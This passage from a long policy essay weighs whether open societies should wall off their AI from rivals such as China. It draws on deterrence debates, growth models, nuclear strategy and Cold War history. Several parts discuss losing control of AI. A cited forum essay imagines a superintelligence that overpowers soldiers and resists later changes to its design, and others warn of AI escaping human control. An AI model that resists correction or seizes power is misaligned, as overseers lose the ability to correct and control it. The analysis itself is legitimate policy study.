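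Critics also disagree about how much time there would be. David Abecassis thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, lists as MAIM's first premise that superintelligence leads to world domination. Wildeford and Delaney question whether one state could gain such an advantage when the United States and China are probably only months apart. These two objections are hard to reconcile, because a gap of months is decisive only if progress is very fast. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Deterrence would be most useful in that range, because states would be frightened by the speed of a takeoff but still have time to stop it.

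The hardest choice is whether to protect AI projects from attack. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would depend on ballistic attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly advise states not to harden their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead recommend more resilience, drawing on the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive a first strike reduced the temptation to launch one. A resilient AI industry might likewise make sabotage pointless. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Vulnerable projects let each side block the other's takeoff,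 while resilient projects remove a reason for war but let the takeoff go ahead, so the better approach depends on whether war or takeoff is the greater danger.

### Competing for users

The Trump administration wants as much of the world as possible to run on American AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, describes the race as one between two "AI stacks", the layers of hardware and software that work together. Werbach quotes him as saying the aim is "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware all over the world". Tokens are the small pieces of text that make up a model's answers, so Krishnan is measuring success by how much American AI is used rather than by how good the models are.

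The administration expects the spread of American AI to speed up American innovation and give Washington more control over AI as it grows more powerful. This spread also offers an alternative to a firewall, because a Chinese model has little influence over people who already prefer an American one, and countries that would never join an American ban might still buy a better American product. According to Werbach, by November 2025 the administration cared more about spreading American infrastructure than about keeping Chinese entities from using it.

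But this control comes from the power to withhold the technology, and each time Washington uses that power, it gives customers another reason to look for a different supplier. Selling to Chinese companies could also speed up a Chinese takeoff if a shortage of compute is holding it back. And a large market share would not necessarily spread open societies' values. Werbach observes that "American AI" used to mean AI from the United States, its allies and others who accepted substantive commitments, but now means AI that runs on American-controlled chips and models. Selling American chips and models to a government that used them to watch its dissidents would therefore count as a success for the American stack.

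Graylin also wants an open world market, but he thinks the race is a myth. He says people in Washington believe that the first country to build AI as capable as an average person will let it improve itself until it can rule the world. He objects that being intelligent doesn't mean knowing everything. Even someone with an IQ of a million would know very little about the world if they were stuck in a room with only game shows to watch. New knowledge requires experiments, which take time and equipment, so he does not expect a fast takeoff.

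He adds that building larger data centres brings diminishing returns. By his rough estimate, ten times the compute might halve a model's error rate, while a small change to the algorithm can bring a five- or tenfold improvement. He says most Chinese laboratories aim for AI that is good enough to use throughout industry, and only one or two share the American ambition. If he is right, a firewall would alienate potential partners to protect against a threat that will probably never arise.

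Open-weight models also benefit from outside help. Graylin says that a closed laboratory can draw on perhaps 2,000 to 5,000 researchers, while any of the world's two or three million AI researchers can improve an open-weight model. A bloc that banned Chinese open-weight models would give up its share of those improvements. He also estimates that Seedance, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance, can produce for five dollars a scene that once cost a million. He thinks such tools could weaken American soft power because anyone can now tell the stories they want. In that case, a film's values would come mostly from the person who made it, not the company that built the tool.

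Graylin's case against a fast takeoff is most persuasive for medicine and manufacturing, where people have to test ideas on bodies and materials. It is weaker for AI research, because laboratories run most of their AI experiments on computers. Compute would still limit the number of experiments, but laboratories would not have to wait for a clinical trial or a new factory. He also relies on the small gap between Chinese and American benchmark scores, which understates how far behind the Chinese models are.

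He is more convincing when he attacks the belief that China would never slow down. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has by his count checked 700 or 800 models before release, and Chinese laboratories are liable for harm their systems cause. American executives who say they would slow down if China did too tend to overlook this. But some of these checks concern propaganda and others concern consumer harms such as addictive content, so they do not show that Beijing would stop a project it believed would decide the military balance.

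### Agreeing on limits before the world divides

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks a division between AI ecosystems would be dangerous. In *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks (excerpted online by the reading group Zen Book Club), he describes two threats to the international system. One is that a few empires, or perhaps only one, might use computers to control the world more tightly than the British or Soviet empire did. The other is that humanity might split along a "Silicon Curtain" between rival digital empires.

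He expects the division to produce more than two spheres. In a passage in The Week's *'India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans'*, he imagines a dozen digital spheres, each with its own political, cultural and religious influences, and warns that the more they compete, the more likely armed conflict becomes. His main objection to a firewall, in another of Zen Book Club's extracts, is that rival empires separated by an opaque curtain could not regulate "the explosive power of AI". Each would have to guess what the others were building, and any empire that held back would risk falling behind.

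Harari says that if India leaves AI to the Chinese and the Americans, they will dominate India within ten years, as the British did when they had trains and India did not. He recommends that India pool its research and agree on rules with the European Union, Brazil, Australia and its South Asian neighbours. To a country outside the two leading powers, the open bloc's firewall could look like one empire's border. But countries that pool their research to escape domination also form a bloc of sorts, so Harari's remedy depends on those countries keeping their systems open to others.

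Chinese officials also argue against separation. Their position amounts to managed interdependence, in which countries keep trading technology and negotiate over particular dangers. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups and barriers that disrupt the AI supply chain. The best argument for this position is McFaul's argument about Taiwan, that dependence gives a country something to lose from a conflict.

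Beijing's view of competition leaves room for such bargaining. Werbach thinks it resembles the Biden administration's. Xi Jinping has urged China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, but he does not talk of winning or losing a war. A government that expects the contest to go on indefinitely, with no single decisive moment, can compete and still make agreements.

Beijing also has an interest in making this argument, since American controls mostly hurt Chinese companies, and it does not always act consistently with the argument. It makes Chinese companies ask permission to buy American processors because it is trying to become less dependent. China seems to want access to foreign technology only for as long as it needs it, which is a weaker commitment than lasting interdependence.

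Defenders of a firewall doubt that either side would keep an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly think wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt only if each could detect and stop cheating by the other. Werbach adds that many dangerous uses of AI have military or intelligence value. For example, neither the United States nor China is likely to give up AI that finds unknown software flaws for cyberattacks. The two countries' interests are closer on preventing accidents and runaway AI.

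The two camps also disagree about when to negotiate. Amodei and Aschenbrenner want the democracies to secure a lead first, because the stronger side can obtain better terms. Harari and Beijing would rather negotiate before the two sides grow further apart. The stronger side will have less to offer if it waits and its controls make the rival independent in the meantime.

### Looking at home

A different objection is that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would threaten liberal democracy whoever built it. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from the idea that democracy depends on a balance of power in which no individual can do too much damage. Suppose that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built the first superintelligence and the head of the project decided to seize power. The system could defeat any soldiers the president sent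 to capture the data centres, and DARPA could refuse if Congress ordered it to hand over the system, so democracy would survive only if whoever controlled the system allowed it to.

The essay allows for two alternatives to a firewall. First, capabilities might advance slowly, with many people controlling AI at every stage and no new generation strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one. This is difficult because frontier models need supercomputers and companies have good reasons not to share their models, which would also make misuse easier. Second, the superintelligence itself might protect democracy and refuse orders to violate people's liberties. Laws might require developers to train it this way and let outsiders audit the training. But a system that refused all such orders would also have to resist later changes to this part of its design, so its makers could not correct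 a mistake.

Several readers thought the essay underestimated existing institutions. One replied that DARPA would probably hand the system to the government, and that officials would step in before it became so powerful. The same reader pointed out that Robert Oppenheimer did not take over the United States when he had the atomic bomb, and that Anthropic responded to its models' hacking abilities by trying to fix vulnerabilities. Another suggested that there might be many superintelligences that could keep one another in check. The first reader's points give some reason to expect good behaviour from the people who first build such a system, but the essay's claim is that nobody could stop them if they behaved badly. The suggestion of many superintelligences answers that claim if no single system becomes far more powerful than the rest.

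If nobody could control the first superintelligence, it would serve no country's values, and it would hardly matter whether its makers had answered to the Chinese or the American government. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Harari told The Week that people might lose control of AI within five to ten years if they are careless.

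Open societies could lose some of their freedoms to AI well before then. Werbach describes how the Department of Government Efficiency, which the second Trump administration set up, pushed to combine federal data and use AI to transform government agencies. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has been pressing for more facial recognition. Werbach suggests that the United States may be closer to China on such uses of AI than to most other Western democracies. The pressure to imitate a rival could make these uses more common.

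A supporter of a firewall can accept all of this and still want one. Citizens of a democracy can vote out a government that misuses AI, at least until AI makes it too strong to remove, but they have no vote in the rival country. The domestic danger is a reason to take other measures as well, and it would be a reason not to build a firewall only if the firewall made that danger worse, for instance by putting AI under secretive government control.

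### Whether a Chinese AGI would be worse than an American one

Most arguments for a firewall assume that it would be worse for China to build the most powerful AI than for the United States to do so. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked LessWrong's readers whether anyone had justified this assumption. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. CCP and USG stand for the Chinese Communist Party and the United States government.) Tomás B., who is a citizen of neither country, supposed for the sake of argument that an AGI would serve the national interest of the power that built it, and asked why foreigners should prefer to live in a world with an American one.

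Erich Grunewald answered by pointing to differences between American and Chinese institutions. He thought China's censorship would make the world less likely to hear about reckless decisions or early warnings of danger, and gave Beijing's suppression of information about the origins of COVID as an example. He also thought American courts, voters and journalists might stop someone who tried to use an early AGI to seize power. He added that the choice is usually whether China gets AGI three to six months after the United States or six to twelve months after, which export controls can affect, and rarely a simple one between an American AGI and a Chinese one.

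Jackson Wagner asked whether the United States or China was likely to build an AGI that did what its makers intended. He thought American laboratories' efforts were inadequate but saw far less work on the problem in China, and he asked where the Chinese counterparts of the American and British AI safety institutes were. Mitchell Porter pointed to a 2024 report by Concordia AI on AI safety in China as evidence that people there did discuss the danger, sometimes including human extinction. China set up a counterpart to those institutes in 2025, according to Werbach, but that does not show how much influence it has over Chinese laboratories.

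The commenters also disagreed about which country would share the gains from AGI more fairly. One of them, sammyboiz, expected the Chinese government to do so, because American productivity growth had mostly enriched the very rich. He thought fair distribution mattered at least a hundred times as much as free speech. Wagner replied that Xi has criticised "welfarism" and prefers to spend on industrial and military strength. Wagner also thought American voters who lost their jobs to AI might vote for a universal basic income, whereas China would have fewer chances to change direction before somebody's hold on power became permanent.

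Those who doubted America's advantage questioned whether its public would have any say. A commenter called Afterimage complained that people compared the values of ordinary Americans with the conduct of China's leaders. He expected both governments to take over their countries' AI projects as the projects became powerful, so foreigners would have to ask how much each government cared about them. In another thread, *About the US vs. China argument*, someone suggested that China is less interventionist and the United States is readier to go to war, but then wondered whether this was only because the United States is stronger. If so, China's past restraint would be a poor guide to its conduct after a takeoff.

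Porter thought the political differences might hardly matter. Neither the American nor the Chinese political system has a place for an agent with godlike powers, so he found it hard to predict a superintelligence's character from either. He cared more about whether a culture contained humane and reflective people, and thought both cultures could produce a friendly AI.

The commenters in this forum thread had little evidence about what either government would do with an AGI. Their institutional arguments are still stronger than their comparisons of national character, because elections and a free press can expose and correct mistakes even under a bad leader. These arguments favour the United States as long as its institutions can restrain whoever controls the AI. If *By Strong Default* is right that they could not restrain whoever controls a superintelligence, most of that advantage disappears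 when supporters of a firewall need it most. People in third countries have even less reason to rely on American institutions, because they cannot vote in American elections.

### Where the positions part

The table compares the firewall view with the competing views on the five points where they disagree. The Trump administration and Graylin have separate rows because they want open markets for different reasons. Few people have addressed every point, so some answers are marked "implied", meaning that they follow from the person's reasoning but were not stated.

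| Position | Could a walled bloc withstand a rival's takeoff? | Does AI carry its makers' values abroad? | Can a country build the wall? | What would it cost? | What would it do to cooperation on safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Yes, if the takeoff is moderate or the bloc has strong AI of its own | Yes, for those who would ban the rival's models | Yes, well enough to help | Less than dependence or defeat (implied) | Little harm, since talks can continue alongside controls |
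| Lead | Only if the bloc is ahead or close behind | Perhaps, but the leader's power matters more | Outward controls can buy time | Worth paying only where it adds to the lead | A comfortable lead allows more caution and a better bargain |
| Deter | Not if the rival reaches superintelligence | Beside the point (implied) | A state can block chip supplies for months or years, but should not rely on that alone (implied) | Less leverage over the rival and a poorer view of its projects (implied) | Harm, because inspections become harder (implied) |
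| Compete for users: Trump administration | Only if the bloc wins the race (implied) | The supplier's control matters more than its values (implied) | Customers will not stay behind it (implied) | Lost customers, influence and innovation | A minor concern beside winning |
| Compete for users: Graylin | Yes, because a decisive takeoff is unlikely (implied) | Less than people fear, because users adapt the tools (implied) | Not for long, because controls encourage Chinese alternatives | Wasted spending, lost talent and alienated partners | Harm to both countries, which share an interest in avoiding catastrophe (implied) |
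| Agree first | Doubtful, because rival blocs may go to war | Yes, according to Harari, who expects each digital sphere to reflect its own traditions | Yes, and that is the danger | A greater risk of conflict and less independence for weaker countries | Severe harm, because divided powers could not regulate AI |
| Look at home | A wall would leave the main danger inside | A controlled system serves whoever controls it, and an uncontrolled one serves nobody | Beside the point (implied) | More secrecy and concentrated power at home (implied) | Harm, if it makes both sides hurry (implied) |

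## Whether an open bloc behind a wall could withstand a rival's takeoff

A walled bloc could lose to a rival's takeoff by falling far behind economically or by being coerced militarily. Or it might hold out, but only by giving up the freedoms it built the wall to protect.

### How one economy could outgrow the rest

The most precise analysis of the economic danger is Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). Davidson asked whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

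In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's today, it will still be eight times the size in a century. Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern because it would let a country turn output into labour. If AI and robots did both the mental and the physical work, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. The growth rate itself would then keep rising, which he calls superexponential growth. He describes it with a simple equation:

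Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, and Y(t) is its output after t years. The equation assumes that the economy's growth rate at any moment equals its output times a constant, k. An economy twice as large therefore grows at twice the rate, and its lead widens every year. When t reaches 1/(k·Y₀), the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and output becomes infinite. No real economy could do that, so the equation can describe only growth before physical limits slow it down.

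Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. If they are right, size brings no such advantage and a walled bloc has little to fear from a rival's growth. He says economies would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of the world's output. He finds it plausible that the most advanced technology would let them double in weeks.

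### A worked example

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose the world contains two sealed blocs that produce 60 and 40 units a year, and that k is 1/1,200. At the start, the larger bloc grows at 5% a year and the smaller at 3.3%.

| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
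| 19 | 1,200 | about 109 | 92% |

A lead of three to two becomes a lead of eleven to one, even though both blocs use the same technology and neither makes a mistake. Most of the change comes in the last four years. In year 10, the smaller bloc is growing faster than it ever has, and its share has fallen by only seven percentage points.

A larger bloc loses its advantage if only the smaller one takes off. Suppose the larger bloc stays at 60 while the smaller one follows the equation and reaches 60 in year 10. If the larger bloc begins its own takeoff then, the two will stay level, but if it begins any later, it will never catch up. Left alone, the smaller bloc's takeoff would take 30 years. If it took 30 months instead, a ten-month head start would be enough for the smaller bloc to draw level.

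With blocs of these sizes, the smaller one needs a head start equal to a third of the length of its takeoff, so the larger bloc can rely less on its size if the takeoff is faster. A seven-month lead, about how far Chinese models now trail American ones, would be enough if the takeoff lasted no more than 21 months.

### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

One objection Davidson considers is that countries that trade share much of their growth, whereas the example above assumes that nothing crosses the border. The relevant size is therefore the trading bloc's. If the United States began with a quarter of world output and every country took off at once, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To be sure of outgrowing the rest, a country or bloc has to begin with more than 50% of world output.

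He thinks that condition is achievable. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable gain from AI would raise the United States' share from 25% to about 70%. (A 25% share cannot grow eightfold, so the comparison only makes sense for the ratio of American output to everyone else's.) By his count, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

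Trade also affects total output. If the two blocs in the example merged into a single economy of 100 and kept their proportions, they would produce 360 and 240 in year 10, compared with 120 and 60 if sealed off. The wall raises the larger bloc's share but makes both blocs poorer, so a government would choose it only if it cared more about its relative position than about its citizens' incomes.

Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. To produce advanced chips alone, the United States would first have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson accepts that a sudden break would do economic damage, but to both sides. If every country's output fell to a third of its current level, a country with most of the world's output would still have most of it. That country could also threaten a break to negotiate better terms, or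 separate gradually so that its output never fell. Once an economy doubles in a year or less, a temporary loss matters much less than it would today.

The only objection Davidson finds fairly convincing is technological diffusion. A follower can copy discoveries that the leader had to make itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century because they could adopt existing technologies.

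An AI leader would find it hard to prevent such copying, because its own companies would profit from spreading the technology. Suppose American companies had the best AI. They could sell thinking, which is worth most when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, and most of the world's supply of those is outside the United States. American AI systems might teach workers in German factories to build better robots. Those robots, and many of the robots they went on to build, would be in Germany. The US government could ban such sales, but the ban would lower American income to raise America's share of future output, and it might send customers to Chinese suppliers.

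A winning bloc might also split. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25, and anyone who foresees this may prefer not to start. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could do the same. Davidson calls his analysis speculative. He does not know how strong diffusion would be after AGI or how hard governments would try to stop it, and he leaves out military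 action.

A temporary lead might still have permanent effects. A leader that reached the limits of technology would stop growing, and others would then catch up unless it had already claimed resources they needed. Davidson gives the example of solar energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90% of the world's economic output might take at least 90% of the energy available in space, and could then keep that share even if others matched its technology.

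### What a wall does to a bloc that is behind

Among Davidson's objections, only diffusion protects followers. A firewall is meant to stop diffusion, so it helps whichever side is ahead. If an open bloc had most of the world's output and the best AI, a working firewall would turn a modest lead into a large one. But an open bloc that had fallen behind would lose its main way of catching up, which could ensure its defeat.

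The case for a firewall is therefore weakest during a takeoff in a hostile country, even though that is when a firewall seems most needed. Fear would drive open societies to cut their ties with the country just when they had the most to learn from it. They would do better to treat exports and imports differently. A lagging bloc would want to keep scarce technology, such as ASML's machines, away from the rival. It would also want its engineers to buy, study and copy as many of the rival's products as they could, even if it kept those products out of government offices.

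If the leader's government understood Davidson's argument, it would restrict what its companies sold abroad, and a lagging bloc could lose access to the leader's technology even if its own borders were open. The bloc would still have some bargaining power if the leader needed its factories, minerals or customers. A wall could then slow the leader's takeoff. It would harm China less than it would harm a small country with excellent AI and few factories, because China already has a huge manufacturing industry.

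### Whether a lead of months would be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Davidson that diffusion would be too slow to matter. If a country with superintelligent AI made technical progress at 100 times the usual pace, foreign engineers who bought one of its products would still need months to work out how it was made and build their own, and by then the product would be obsolete.

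He also expects far fewer secrets to leak. If AI systems did all the research, no human employees would know the secrets, and no human spy could join the team. Cyberattacks would become harder because the leader would have better defences.

If progress ran at 100 times the usual pace, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo illustrates how a small country could then beat a large one by asking what Israel's armed forces could do to American forces from 50 years earlier. By this reasoning, China or perhaps even Israel could outgrow everyone else after a six-month head start, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. He is not sure a blockade would work, because that depends on how much industry and raw material the leader needs to get started.

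Davidson answered that copying would speed up too if the followers had capable AI of their own. Copying is easier than inventing because the copier starts with clues, and he saw no reason why AI should speed up inventing more than copying. Kokotajlo replied that the followers' AI would not be good enough. In *AI 2027*, when the leader's research reaches 100 times normal speed, a project six months behind still has AI that is worse than the best human researchers. Davidson granted that in such a scenario a country relying on the second-best AI could plausibly be too slow to catch up by copying.

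Davidson and Kokotajlo's remaining disagreement is mostly about industry. Davidson expects the initial burst of software progress to run out, after which followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If the leader still needed years to build robots and power plants, the followers could catch up in that time. Companies such as ASML could also refuse the leader's terms and wait six months for a second buyer. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could find ways around such companies, and that industry would grow while AI was still becoming more intelligent.

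The size of the leader's advantage depends heavily on how quickly machines can build more machines. Davidson has estimated that soon after AGI, physical capital (factories, robots and other equipment) would double in about a year. At that rate, a six-month head start would make the leader's stock about 1.4 times as large as its rivals', a serious advantage but one they could withstand. If the stock doubled every month, the same head start would make it 64 times as large. Kokotajlo gives a chance of between 5% and 50% to an extreme case in which superintelligent AI systems go from a data centre to building microscopic machines in under three months.

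Kokotajlo's argument implies that a wall protects less and also matters less. If a takeoff is too fast for copying to keep up, a lagging bloc loses little by cutting itself off, because open borders would not have saved it. A wall harms a lagging bloc most in a takeoff of moderate speed, which is also when walls look most useful for keeping out foreign influence.

### Nuclear weapons and an AI lead

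A 50-year lead in military research would have decided most wars in history. But the countries at the centre of both blocs have nuclear weapons, and a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities may be able to deter an attack without matching its enemy's economy.

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, which Nikita Lalwani explained to 80,000 Hours is a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. While both sides have this ability, attacking first is suicidal. An AI lead would end deterrence only if it let one side destroy nearly all of the other's weapons in a surprise attack, or stop nearly all of those that survived.

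The political scientist James Fearon argues that neither is likely, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. His main example is North Korea, which has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Without nuclear weapons or a strong ally, it would be helpless against a determined great power, but its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Fearon reasons that if a country this poor can deter the United States, enormous growth from AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

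He compares earlier wars between great powers to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, which favours a country defending its own territory and government.

Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming attack reliable. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned on the first attempt, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. An AI system could not calculate the chance of success with any confidence because it would have no data from similar attacks. The defender could make the problem harder by using decoys or by choosing its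 moves at random, since even a superintelligence cannot predict a coin toss made in private.

Missile defence would also have to be nearly perfect, and an enemy could get around it in many ways, such as with missiles that change course unpredictably, underwater drones, or small bombs smuggled in beforehand. A colleague of Fearon's suggests that if AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the United States could move its missile submarines to Lake Superior and Russia could move its own to Lake Baikal. Fearon admits that none of this would help against an AI that could control people's minds. He adds that if we may assume AI could have any power the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get such an AI first would make little sense, because people could not trust even their own government with it.

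The opposite case is that a leader could build weapons faster than a follower could build protection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s. A country with an AI lead might then afford the infrastructure for a disarming attack, while countries with weaker AI struggled to respond in time. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale suggests that this might involve large satellite networks to watch mobile launchers and huge numbers of interceptors to stop any missiles that survived. The leader might not have to attack, because an opponent that realized it could no longer retaliate might give in.

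The two sides disagree more about how quickly attackers and defenders could adapt than about what is physically possible. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken today's arsenal if it stayed unchanged, but he expects the country that owns it to adapt. pimpale expects the attacker to adapt faster, but notes that some countermeasures, such as tunnels and decoys, are relatively quick to build. By the same rough estimate, a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into the ability to disarm an enemy. That is long enough for the other side to put more submarines to sea and disperse its launchers, unless AI speeds up construction as much as Kokotajlo fears. Fearon's argument is stronger for any takeoff that takes years, because the attacker has to defeat every countermeasure, while the defender needs only a few weapons to get through.

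People may act on the fear of a disarming attack even if none is possible. In 2018, RAND researchers found that a country that fears AI could track its missiles might build more weapons or even consider striking first (Defense One, *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*, 2018). In a collection by Sarah Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller similarly argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when no government can be sure how far its rivals have got. A firewall would make that uncertainty worse if it also cut off the research contacts through which each side learns about the other.

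Nuclear weapons would protect some parts of an open bloc better than others. Fearon expects early users of AI to gain an advantage in fights over territory that is not vital to a nuclear power, and he mentions a possible Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Many members of an American-led bloc, including Japan, South Korea and Germany, have no nuclear weapons and rely on an American promise to defend them. For that promise to hold in Fearon's auction model, the United States would have to bid as high for Seoul as for Seattle. A rival with a large AI lead might therefore break up the bloc by frightening its members one at a time, without threatening the American mainland.

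Fearon worries more about small groups than about great powers. He expects AGI to make biological and chemical weapons easier to build, and to help people spread distrust until governments and societies can no longer act together. A wall would offer little protection from either, because the attackers could be inside it.

### What the American nuclear monopoly shows

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. That monopoly is the closest historical parallel to a long lead in a revolutionary military technology, and the Soviet Union was in the position of the bloc that had to withstand it.

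The American nuclear lead was smaller than it looked. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of Soviet behaviour in this period, the United States had two warheads at the end of 1945, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Until mid-1948 it had only about 30 to 35 bombers that could carry them, all of which needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948 and ordered a practice attack, no crew hit its target.

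American planners knew these weapons alone would not win a war. As Holloway recounts in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, a committee reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun most of Western Europe within months. The Americans expected to retreat, bomb, mobilise and then fight their way back onto the continent, much as they had in the Second World War.

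The four-year American monopoly did make Stalin careful, though not obedient. He dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran and stopped pressing Turkey for control of its straits. In 1948 he blockaded West Berlin, but when the Americans got around the blockade he accepted defeat instead of fighting. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* credits the American bomb with part of this restraint, but notes little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed a nuclear response when deciding what to do about Berlin. Holloway finds that the bomb also made Stalin more stubborn, because he feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure.

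The Soviet Union also used the time to build its own bomb. Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and with help from spies inside the American project, it tested a bomb several years sooner than the CIA had thought probable. A lagging country could catch up because the secret leaked and because the leader's advantage in bombs did not help it invent the next weapon any faster.

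Unlike the American nuclear lead, an AI lead might compound, and the know-how might be harder to steal if no human possessed it. The American monopoly may also have ended just before it became decisive. The stockpile grew from two warheads to 170 in four years, and its total explosive power grew about a hundredfold, even though the country was at peace and Truman was reluctant to use the bomb again. The outcome could have been different if the monopoly had lasted a few more years, or if the government had been determined to exploit it. The history is therefore evidence that a lead in time is not automatically a lead in power, but it is much less reassuring about a leader that could turn designs into large arsenals within months.

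### Becoming like the rival

The Soviet Union is an awkward model for an open society. Stalin put the chief of his secret police, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of the atomic bomb project and poured resources into it while the country was still in ruins after the war. A free country trying to catch up with a rival's takeoff would face some of the same pressure to concentrate money, talent and authority in a secret programme.

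The American political scientist Harold Lasswell described where this could lead in his 1941 essay "The Garrison State". He imagined countries feeling so permanently endangered that specialists on violence became their most powerful group. These specialists would manage the economy to build military strength and use propaganda to keep up morale. The symbols of democracy might survive, but elections would no longer decide much. Lasswell presented this as a possibility to watch for, not a prediction.

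According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, many American officials after World War II thought that if the Soviet Union took control of Europe's industry, the United States would have to become a garrison state even if nobody ever invaded it. A bloc behind a wall is in a similar situation if its rival is growing much faster, because it may keep its territory and still feel that it has to stay on a permanent war footing.

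The United States did not become a garrison state during the four decades of the Cold War. In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), the political scientist Aaron Friedberg attributes this to Americans' long-standing suspicion of central power and to institutions that gave opponents of a stronger state many chances to block it. Taxpayers and members of Congress resisted higher taxes. Plans for universal military training and for government direction of industry failed, and private companies made most of the weapons. The government adapted its strategy to what the public would accept, relying on advanced technology instead of a vast army. Friedberg thinks these limits helped the United States outlast the Soviet Union, which exhausted itself through its spending.

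Holloway's account of the 1950s fits this explanation. The American defence budget tripled between 1950 and 1953. President Eisenhower concluded that federal spending had begun to damage the economy, so he adopted a policy that relied more on nuclear weapons, which cost less than soldiers. Deterrence thus helped protect the country's freedom as well as its security. An open bloc with a secure arsenal could likewise choose not to match everything its rival did.

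Friedberg's explanation depends partly on the government's need for its citizens. It could not fight without soldiers or pay for weapons without taxes, so people who objected had something to withhold. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their people partly because they depend on their work, taxes and cooperation, and that AI could remove this dependence. If AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the revenue, and machines did much of the policing and fighting, citizens would lose their leverage without any coup or rebellion by the machines. Competition would speed this up, since a state that kept slow, expensive humans in charge would lose ground to one that did not.

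This argument is theoretical and does not show that elections and courts would stop working. Much of the resistance Friedberg describes went through Congress, whose constitutional power over the budget would remain even if the money came from data centres. But a legislature can use that power only if it understands what it is funding, which would be hard if the most important projects were secret and moved faster than its hearings.

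Leading would bring its own dangers. Forethought's analysis suggests that the United States could outgrow the world only if it acted as one well-coordinated body, which it does not do now. Its companies compete for foreign customers, and many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies and making everyone poorer for the sake of dominance. Davidson notes that this resistance might disappear if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. A broad coalition of democracies might avoid that, but it would still need to stop its own companies from making many profitable sales. As a bloc got better at the coordination that Davidson's argument requires, it would become less like the society that Friedberg credits with resisting the garrison state.

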